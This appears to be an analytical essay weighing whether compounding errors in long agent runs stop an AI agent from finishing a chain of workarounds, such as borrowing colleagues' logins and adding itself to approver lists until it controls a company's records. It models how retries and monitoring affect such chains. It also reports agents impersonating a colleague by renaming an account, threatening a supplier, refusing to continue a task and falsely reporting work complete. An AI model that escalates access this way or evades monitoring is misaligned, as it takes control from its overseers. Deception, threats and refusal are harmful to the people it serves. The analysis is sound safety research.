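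"Variance" here, though, means scatter across different starting points rather than across repeated attempts at the same problem, because the models always chose the most likely next digit. RobertM also objected that the small models' bias came from lack of ability, and so is not evidence about models that are able to act but have the wrong goal. A commenter defended the experiment as some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimizers, but left open how strong that evidence is.

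The most relevant result for a chain of workarounds is that larger models followed the correct path for longer before leaving it, and the largest followed it almost perfectly to the end. The remaining errors were mostly variance, but they were fewer and came later.

### Why the researchers expect industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues gave two reasons to expect errors to become less consistent as runs get longer, though they didn't test why this happens. One is that language models are dynamical systems, meaning that their next state depends on their present one, as with the weather. Very few dynamical systems optimize a fixed goal. They have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, in the paper's terms, so a system chosen at random would have no chance of being one.

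RobertM replied with a passage he had an AI model write, which argued that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both because training is nothing like choosing a system at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that developers have to work hard to get almost any interesting property, including acting as an optimizer. But if his argument shows only that, it gives no reason to expect the steady pursuit of goals to be harder to train than grammar.

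RobertM added that AI companies are working hard on systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies are trying to reduce the total error, and aren't putting meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it undermines the brake argument. Whether an agent gets through the eight rows of the office example depends on how often it fails. If companies reduce the total error, agents will complete more chains, however the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

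The other reason is that variance accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. If each of 100 steps adds an independent random error of the same size, the typical deviation at the end is ten times that of a single step. If the agent removes half of its current deviation before each new error, the typical deviation levels off at about 1.15 times that of a single step. The researchers pointed out that real actions are often irreversible, which makes correction difficult or impossible. The argument from accumulation is better than the first, but how much it supports depends on how often agents can notice and fix their mistakes, as they might when a failed login returns an error message.

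Hägele and colleagues illustrated their forecast of industrial accidents with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. The forecast is about what kind of failure to expect, and their example is a catastrophe, so it gives little reason to think the failures will be mild.

They also described how consistent errors could return. If developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the model may learn it faithfully and do the wrong thing every time. They worried that this error would come to dominate in such settings, because the others shrink as models become more capable. Workarounds could well be errors of this kind. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and seldom penalizes it for how it got past an obstacle, the agent learns to look for workarounds reliably. It might use a different login from run to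 run but still use one every time.

### The dispute over the word

RobertM illustrated how far the measure is from the everyday meaning of "incoherence" with a hypothetical model that has a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its error-incoherence would be close to 1, and he asked why that should reassure anyone that the model wouldn't coherently pursue goals against his interests.

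Sohl-Dickstein thought that it would be a much better position to be in. He expected that if such a model did pursue a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, it would not do so consistently across copies or over time. The claim about copies follows from what the team measured, but the claim about time does not, at least in the language model experiments. He based the claim about time on the results on length, which compare separate attempts. A model could pursue one mistaken aim throughout a single attempt and still act differently in all the others.

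Sohl-Dickstein and a co-author accepted part of the criticism. The co-author, who had suggested the narrower name for the measure, also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper. The revised post uses "error incoherence" and describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein also wrote that the measure is separate from how total error changes with capability and from how self-consistent a model's successful runs are. In the abstract they submitted to the conference, Hägele and colleagues wrote that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. The revised abstract limits this claim to the models' failures.

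A third critic thought the measure lumps together failures with different causes. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a model may lose track of important information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose wrongly. The essay predicts that the first explains most of the rise with length. It proposes testing this by restoring the lost information just before the decision and checking whether the error goes away, but it reports no results. Even if the prediction is right, it supports the brake argument only where agents forget the task and not a safety warning.

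### Newer measurements

Other researchers have since run agents repeatedly on the same tasks, mostly without measuring error-incoherence. They agree that identical runs often end differently. In *AgentLens* (2026), one mid-range model attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. So at least 16 of its failures were on cases it could pass, compared with five on the case it never passed. This fits the view that failures are accidents, at least for a mid-range model.

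Current models' results also vary between runs of the same task. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) had agents work out the design of electronic circuits by experimenting on the circuits' pins, with two runs at each of 18 tasks. With no guidance about the circuit's function, the scores of GPT-6 Astra's two runs differed by 15.4 percentage points on average, and those of Claude Opus 5.5 by 16.0. With guidance, the gaps shrank to 11.0 and 7.1 points. Two weaker models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had small gaps only because both of their runs scored near zero. A low score was also consistent in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, where one model scored 0.10 on all three runs at a task. Other models' runs at the same task had very different results, and the variation was greatest on complex tasks that involved several applications.

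More capable models can also be more consistent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 agent runs on a set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate model and the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, against 4.2 for the older Llama 3.1 70B. On the hardest questions, consistent behavior did not indicate a correct answer. Of the 61 cases of consistent behavior, 52 were scored as wrong, though about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words. Hard tasks therefore produce consistent errors as well as the scattered ones seen in the hot mess results.

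Graham and colleagues suspected that some of the variation in earlier studies came from unclear questions or from models that had no preference. They wrote 175 short questions on which a sensible model should have a settled view, and asked each one 20 times. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave on average only about 1.06 incompatible positions per question. Several versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves far more. Graham and colleagues designed the method to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim that the standard models are coherent in general. The questions also needed a single reply and no actions, so a good result is weak evidence of coherence in long runs.

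Premise 2 needs a link between variation across runs and trouble within a run, and few of the newer studies address it. The most useful is *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which compares successful and failed runs by the same models. It finds that capable agents gradually drift away from the usual way of doing a task because of chance in how they choose their next words. In all 11 model families, the drift was cumulative and didn't come from single early mistakes. This conclusion assumes that the chance differences between runs have no other hidden cause. If that assumption holds, some of the scatter between runs is a symptom of weak coherence within them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which identical runs on SWE-bench diverged within the first few percent of their text. The two findings are compatible, since two runs can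 differ early and both succeed, but scatter alone is poor evidence that an agent is losing coherence.

There is also a little evidence on contradictions within a single explanation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) looks at explanations from agents that failed a test of waiting. Some explanations argued both for waiting and for giving in: 0.43% of those with the fewest reasoning words, such as "because" and "if", and 1.89% of those with the most. The direction agrees with the hot mess results, but the correlation was only 0.04.

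### From error-incoherence to broken chains

Premise 2 is about how often long chains break, which error-incoherence doesn't measure because it is a share of the errors. Consider two office agents. One always stops at the closed folder in the first row and asks the manager for help, so it never completes a chain. If we score it on whether it publishes the report, its error-incoherence is 0. The other gets past each obstacle 99% of the time and fails at random otherwise, so it completes all eight rows about 92% of the time. By the rule for a single test, its error-incoherence is also 0.92. If we want chains to break, the first agent is better, even though its errors are perfectly consistent.

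We could instead score the agents on safety, so that a run passes unless it ends with the agent in control of the company's records. If one run in a million ends that way, the pass rate and the error-incoherence are both 0.999999. Any rare disaster will look almost purely accidental by this measure because it is rare. This also slightly weakens the forecast of industrial accidents, since part of it follows from the definition whenever models seldom fail.

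The experiments support a narrower claim, that many failures on long tasks are slips by an agent that could have succeeded, and that the slips differ from run to run. Chains of workarounds will therefore probably break at unpredictable places, and some probably won't break at all. *When Agents Fail* (2026) gives an idea of how much runs vary in ordinary work. The best of four runs beat the average of the four in all 76 combinations of model and software tested, though any variation at all would produce that result. For one combination, the gap on a set of software tasks was 19.4 percentage points.

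Slips are also a weaker brake than fixed inabilities, because an agent can get past them by trying again. Hägele and colleagues noted that retrying often fixes the failures they studied. An agent that can never edit the list of approvers will stop at the fourth row however often it tries. An agent that fails at that step half the time has an 87.5% chance of getting through within three tries, if each try is independent.

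## How errors compound over a chain, and what recovery changes

The case for premise 2 starts from simple multiplication. Suppose an agent gets each step of a run right with probability $p$, errors at different steps are independent of each other, and nobody repairs them. The chance that the agent gets two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance that it gets all $n$ right is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

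If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, about half of its runs reach 69 steps without an error, because $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$. At 99.9%, about half reach 693, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors gets about ten times as far. Each row of the office agent's table would take several steps, such as searching the shared notes, finding the login and trying it on the folder. If each row takes 20 steps, the eight rows take 160. The agent would then complete the chain in 20% of runs at 99% accuracy per step, and in 85% at 99.9%.

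### LeCun's argument against language models

The formula became well known through an argument against language models, which write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun, a machine learning researcher then at Meta, called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to the trade news site PPC Land, he was still presenting the argument at New York University in September 2025.

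LeCun knew that the formula assumes errors are independent. In an interview from the same month as the lecture (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called this "a very strong assumption". The interviewer asked whether the truth might exert a kind of gravitational pull, since it is presumably well represented in the training data. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but that far more questions remain uncovered. His reply explains why models might make errors on unfamiliar questions, but not why a model could never recover from an error.

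The main weakness of LeCun's argument is that it ignores recovery. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. With a 1% error rate per token, the formula gives a model an even chance of going wrong within about 70 tokens, which is a short paragraph. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 worked for 30 hours on its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When the proof checker rejects a line, the model can write another. LeCun's argument has failed as a forecast of what language models could do, though the formula may still describe agents that get no such feedback.

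The formula also treats every token as equally important. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into a few key ones, which depend on distant parts of the text, and a large majority that grammar and the nearby words largely determine. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text are of the key kind. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, they estimate that

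$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate for the ordinary tokens, is close to zero. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens depends on ten key ones, each with a 1% error rate, and errors elsewhere almost never happen. The answer is correct about 90% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all these quantities together on one test, so this is a plausible model with indirect support.

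The same reasoning applies to the office agent. A clumsy search or a misspelled note does no harm, because the chain depends on a few actions that have to work. It therefore makes more sense to count those actions than tokens or even steps.

### What repair does to the formula

If the agent makes an error at a share $e$ of its steps but repairs a share $r$ of those errors before they end the attempt, only the unrepaired ones count, and

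$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

An agent that makes errors at 1% of its steps and repairs nine in ten is as likely to complete a chain of a given length as one that makes errors at 0.1% and repairs none. Half of its runs last 693 steps, compared with 69 if it repaired no errors. Better recovery can therefore lengthen chains as much as better accuracy.

The success rate still falls to zero in the end, because some errors are never repaired. Miranda also describes a case where every error is repairable and the agent alternates between being on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step and returns with probability 0.1, the chance that it is on track settles at $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or about 91%, and stays there however long the run continues.

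Studies of ordinary tasks suggest that agents are often poor at repairing errors because they don't notice them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures don't measure how often agents recover in general, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and then succeeded.

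One of their examples looks like a workaround chain that broke early. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The chat system had delivered the message, so the agent got no error showing that it had written to the wrong person.

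*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' inability to notice their first error is a bigger problem in long runs than how often they make errors. It adds that an outside signal can let them recover. This weakens the argument that errors act as a brake on dangerous chains of actions, because obstacles usually give such a signal, as a failed login does. Agents may therefore recover better from a failed workaround than from a wrong number in a spreadsheet that nobody points out.

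### Ord's constant hazard rate

The steps in a real task are hard to count. The research organisation METR avoids this problem by measuring a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes in half of its attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. Under this rule, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of work, measured by how long the task would take a human. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, a half-life equal to the agent's time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance at two hours and about 6% at four. To have a 99% chance, it needs a task about a seventieth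 as long as its horizon, or just under a minute.

This curve fitted METR's data on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. Ord thought the fit was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. These claims are close to what premise 2 requires. He added that METR's tasks may be unrepresentative, since a computer could score all of them, they involved no other agents, and they put few limits on resources.

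People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also noted that the human data combine people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard.

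A good fit to this curve is weak evidence about its cause. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested it on 3,840 attempts at 50 mathematical programming problems, sorted into six groups by human solving time. An exponential curve fitted the success rates well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.92 across 22 model configurations (1 would be perfect). But they pointed out that these problems usually depend on finding a single mathematical idea, after which there isn't much left to get wrong. So the curve can appear even without a long chain of steps.

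### Hamilton's falling hazard rate

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right).$$

The scale $\lambda$ stretches the curve, and the shape $\kappa$ sets how the hazard changes during the task. When $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when it is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does in a machine that wears out. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

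This changed Ord's mind, and in February he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits better, but that shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. He also noted that better models had a lower hazard throughout, while the shape had changed little over the years.

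The difference is small near the 50% horizon and very large far beyond it. At $m$ times the horizon, the chance of success is $0.5^{\,m^{\kappa}}$, which gives these figures:

| Shape | A tenth of the 50% horizon | Twice the horizon | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 27% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

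If the office agent's chain were as demanding as a task ten times its horizon, about 65 times as many chains would be completed with a shape parameter of 0.6 as with a constant hazard. Incoherence and derailment would still stop most runs, but much less reliably.

I wouldn't put much weight on the figures in the last column, because they depend on the choice of curve. Ord reports that METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and that the two differ widely at the extremes. METR's curve is $1/(1+(t/h)^{\beta})$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. At a hundred times the horizon, it gives a success rate of about 1% if $\beta$ is 1, while the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 0.002% and a constant hazard gives practically zero. The brake argument is largely about what happens that far beyond the horizon, where METR has little data.

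### Why a curve across tasks can't settle the matter

Hamilton and Ord drew conclusions about what happens during a task from a curve that compares different tasks. METR's data give the shares of one-hour tasks and of separate two-hour tasks that an agent completes. They don't track an agent from the first hour of a task to the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that we can't infer from such a curve that the hazard falls within a task. Ord had mentioned this difficulty in a footnote in 2025.

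Suppose, for example, that at every length half the tasks are forgiving, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are treacherous, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent completes 92% of the forgiving one-hour tasks and 25% of the treacherous ones. Its overall success rate is 58% at one hour, 45% at two, 36% at four and 25% at eight. If all tasks had the same constant hazard and the agent completed 58% of the one-hour tasks, it would complete only about 1% of the eight-hour tasks. The overall rate falls more slowly in the mixed case because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the forgiving ones. Someone who saw only the overall curve would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

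Tasks with a rising hazard can produce the same curve if they differ enough from each other. Zhao proved that, under a standard model of such differences, a fitted shape of 0.6 implies only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6, so it could be 1 or 2.

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If the agent attempts a task twice, the chance that both runs succeed is the square of the chance that one does. With a constant hazard, doubling a task's length also squares the chance of success, so two successes on a one-hour task should be exactly as common as one success on a two-hour task. In the invented example, the agent succeeds twice on 84% of the forgiving one-hour tasks and 6% of the treacherous ones, or 45% overall, which is also its single-run success rate at two hours.

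The matching length is under two hours if the hazard rises within a task, because the total risk then doubles before the length does, and over two hours if the hazard falls.

Zhao applied this test to two overlapping releases of METR's public records of individual runs. In the older release, the five leading models were o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For these models, the estimated matching length was only about 1.2 to 1.35 times the original, and all five 95% intervals were below twice the original. This suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

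The newer release gave a less clear result. Zhao preferred to compare runs that METR had launched at different times, since runs launched together may share the same technical fault. Only five leading models had enough such runs, and the intervals for three of them pointed to a rising hazard. METR's human times for many tasks are expert estimates. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models' intervals ruled out a constant hazard. But in the main analyses of both releases, no model had an interval wholly in the range of a falling hazard.

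These results rest on assumptions that we can't check with the data. Runs of the same task must be independent, because a shared fault would make their outcomes agree, which would look like a rising hazard. The mix of forgiving and unforgiving tasks must be the same at every length, and METR's choice of which tasks to run again must not distort that mix. The type of curve METR uses must also be the right one for the overall success rate.

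A more basic assumption is that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that goes on for longer. Long tasks might instead be harder in a way that human time doesn't capture. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder outside that range. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Zhao concedes that METR's data fit both explanations, and that choosing between them would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

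Scoring every step of a run avoids much of this difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. These findings fit a rising hazard, as do experiments in which one error makes the next more likely. Overall, the evidence now leans against the idea that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, which somewhat supports premise 2.

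The brake argument as a whole gains less. To estimate how many chains will be completed across thousands of companies, we need the mixed curve, whatever happens within each task. Some companies will have shared passwords and loose permissions that make chains easier to complete, and most of the completed chains will come from those companies.

### Retries in the office agent's run

Suppose each attempt at a link in the office agent's chain works 30% of the time. If the agent gets only one attempt per link, as assumed so far, it completes all eight links in $0.3^8$ of its runs. That is about 0.007%, or one run in 15,000, which a manager could reasonably consider safe.

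If a failed try has no consequences and the agent can make five independent tries at each link, it fails a link only when all five tries fail. Its chance of getting past a link is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$, and its chance of getting past all eight is $0.83^8$, or about 23%.

| Tries allowed at each link | Chance of getting past one link | Chance of completing all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.007% |
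| 2 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 66% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% |

The agent is no more accurate in the last row than in the first. With no limit on tries, it would need about 27 actions on average to complete the chain, which is few for an agent that works all afternoon. An agent that looks very unreliable when judged on single tries may well still gain control of the company's records.

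However, the tries have to be independent, and real ones often aren't. An agent that enters the same wrong password five times has in effect made one attempt. In the extreme case, 30% of companies have a weakness at a given link and the rest have none, so further tries add nothing and the figure stays at 0.007%. METR's data suggest that fixed differences of this kind are common. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found a model's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. But that finding is about whole tasks, and an agent that meets a locked folder during a task can try something different the second time. A realistic figure for the office chain lies between the two extremes.

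A failed try may also alert somebody who stops the run. If each failed try has a 10% chance of doing so, an agent with up to five tries per link completes the chain in about 8% of runs instead of 23%. If the chance is 50%, the figure falls to 0.2%, and if every failed try ends the run, it is back to 0.007%. Catching failed tries is therefore very effective, but the company is then relying on monitoring for protection, and the brake argument was attractive because it didn't rely on monitoring.

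The calculation also assumes that every run has the same chance at each link. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and reports that long runs seem to go either fine or badly wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributed this to positive correlation between errors at different steps. I think that explanation is mistaken, because at the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more runs with no errors at all. Reliability would fall faster only if the error rate rose during the run or with the length of the task.

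Clustering can greatly change how often rare events happen. Suppose that one run in ten takes place in a lax company where each link works 84% of the time, and in the other nine each link works 24% of the time. The average is still 30%. With a single try at each link, the agent now completes the chain in about 2.5% of runs instead of 0.007%, and nearly all the completed chains happen in the lax company. Even an accurate average success rate per link can therefore be a very bad guide to how many chains the agent completes.

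### Errors that an agent can't retry

After some errors, an agent can't try again. It can't take back an email it has sent, and if it deletes the only copy of the report, it has nothing left to publish. Too many wrong passwords may lock the account. Wang and colleagues note that restoring an agent to an earlier saved state doesn't reverse its effects on outside systems, and that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

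An agent won't retry a step if it hasn't noticed the error, as in the Alex Turner case. Retrying may also fail if the mistake is in the agent's plan. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes a model that fails to carry out a plan, which accumulating errors can explain, from one that may be unable to make a good plan in the first place. Retries do little to help a model that can't plan. This weakness affects the office agent less because its chain needs no overall plan.

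An irreversible mistake also doesn't necessarily break the chain. If the agent accidentally deletes a client's file in the third row, the deletion may be impossible to undo, but the agent can still add itself to the list of approvers in the fourth. Errors act as a brake only if they take away the agent's access, its time or its reason to continue.

### How far ordinary tasks are a guide

Most of the evidence on compounding comes from tasks with definite right answers. METR's agents succeed only if an automatic check accepts what they submit. A workaround has a looser standard. In the first row of the office example, any login that opens the folder will do, and so will an old copy of the figure in somebody's email, though the copy wouldn't give the agent a colleague's access for the second row. If an agent can try three independent ways past an obstacle and each works 30% of the time, it gets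 past 66% of the time. An agent's record on software tasks could therefore make a chain of workarounds look less likely than it is.

Measuring the chain in human time may mislead in the same direction. Changing a setting or approving a request takes a person a minute or two, so someone who knew the company's systems might finish all eight rows within an hour. The longest horizon in Zhao's analysis, for GPT-5.2, was already about 17 hours. The chain may therefore be short on METR's scale, even though it has many obstacles. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have timed people on workarounds.

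Other differences make real chains harder than the tests. A failed attempt on a METR task usually loses the agent only time, and the tasks involve no colleague who might notice a strange login. In a real company, a single detected attempt may end the chain. METR's tasks also measure whether an agent can do something it has been told to do. An agent that reaches a closed folder may be able to find another login but still stop and ask for permission, which ends the chain for a reason unrelated to compounding errors.

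## How agents lose the task during long runs

Calculations of compounding error treat all failures the same, but a chain of workarounds breaks only if the agent stops getting past obstacles. On a long task, an agent may misread its situation, forget a rule, forget the purpose of the work, or stop doing much. Some of these failures end a chain, and others help it continue.

Agents do worse in long runs. In *HandsOffBench* (2026), agents worked on 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications, and a project could take thousands of steps. The strongest model fully completed at most 38.5% of the subtasks, and no agent finished a whole project. Agents did substantially better when they were given some of the same subtasks separately, with the same scoring. However, they may not have lost track of the task in every failed project. Later subtasks used numbers and files from earlier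 ones, so one wrong figure near the start could spoil work that the agent otherwise did well.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

A language model first learns by imitating human-written text, and much of its later training uses examples of work that is going well. An error can put an agent in a situation that this training seldom covers. The agent is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further from anything familiar. Similarly, a learner driver who has only watched good drivers may not know what to do the first time the car slides towards a ditch.

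This can make errors far more damaging than the simple formula implies. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in familiar situations but gets every step wrong after its first error. Over 100 steps, it will make about 37 errors on average, compared with one if each error had no effect on later steps.

Real agents aren't that fragile, partly because developers now also train them by reinforcement learning. The model practises on its own attempts, including those that have started to go wrong, and training rewards the ones that end well. Most tests of programming agents reveal little about how much this helps because, as *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, they start the agent from a clean state. *SWE-Residual* instead uses 198 starting points built from the work of earlier agents that had reported a task complete although hidden tests still failed. The next agent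 gets the original request and the flawed work, with no hint of what is wrong, which puts it in much the same position as an agent halfway through its own bad run.

Workarounds also lead agents into unfamiliar situations. Training data probably contains few examples of an agent that has logged in as a colleague and is rearranging the team's computing quota. A workaround chain may therefore be more fragile than an ordinary task of the same length. But a settings page looks the same whoever has logged in, and the agent may already know how to use it. Unfamiliarity should break some chains, mostly at companies with unusual systems.

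### Derailment in Vending-Bench

The best-known derailments come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025), which tested models that are now long out of date. An agent ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It found suppliers, ordered goods by email, and told a second agent when to restock the machine, collect the cash or change the prices. These tasks are not difficult, and the experiment tested whether the agent could keep doing them over a run of up to 2,000 messages. Most runs used around 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of database.

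Each model made five runs, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run, and its other four failed within days.

The failures usually began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed the goods had arrived that morning, although they could arrive later in the day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. A person would have waited or checked again, but the models often strayed from the task and rarely recovered. This fits the account of unfamiliar situations, although Backlund and Petersson didn't test that explanation.

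In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier increasingly severe threats every day and cut its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, it spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions in words instead of calling its tools.

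All three runs derailed, but the failures would affect a chain of workarounds differently. The o3-mini failure would end the chain, because an agent that can't call its tools can't get past an obstacle. Sonnet's would probably end it too, although Sonnet kept sending emails for some time after it had given up on the business. Haiku's run fits the brake argument less well, because Haiku stopped running the business but kept trying to get past an obstacle, and tried harder every day. It had few ways to do this except email. An office agent that fixated on a locked folder in the same way would have many more ways to try to get into it.

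A run can also look derailed and then recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. It could recover only because the test's software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped using its tools.

A full memory doesn't seem to cause an immediate breakdown. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the average day on which it stopped selling. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory was full. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. However, nine averages are very little data, and a full memory could still cause a breakdown later, when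 the agent needs a detail that has dropped out.

All the models also used their tools less as time went on, and o3-mini had long periods in which it only waited for the next day. Agents still become less active in longer and more recent experiments. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a coding agent ran by itself for tens of hours. After a few hours it became less active and often fell into idling loops, even though the software summarized its history whenever it grew too long. Every hour, the researchers reminded the agent to update its memory files and then restarted its session, which they found helped. Idling stops a chain of workarounds, but a user who wants the work finished can counter it with scheduled restarts.

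Later simulated businesses run for longer, such as Vending-Bench 2, which according to *AutoVend* (2026) covers a simulated year.

### Mistakes that breed mistakes

An agent's context, the text it works from at each step, includes a record of its earlier actions. Language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a record full of mistakes may lead to more of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning and tests it with a deliberately dull task.

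The experiment was designed to separate planning (deciding what to do) from execution (doing it), so the model was given the plan and all the knowledge it needed. It got a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the right totals after those two words are 12 and 7. Each update was scored separately, so an early mistake didn't automatically make the later turns wrong. A model that wrongly answered 13 after "apple" could still score on the next turn by answering 8, which is 13 − 5.

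The first models tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, so its average accuracy over those turns was below about 95.5%. Larger models lasted longer, though the task needed no extra knowledge. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers, but they struggled when they had to look things up and keep a running total at the same time.

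Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. The cause might have been the growing length of the context or the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect, so greater size largely solved that problem. It did not solve self-conditioning, because accuracy at turn 100 fell even for these very large models when the researchers put more errors into the history.

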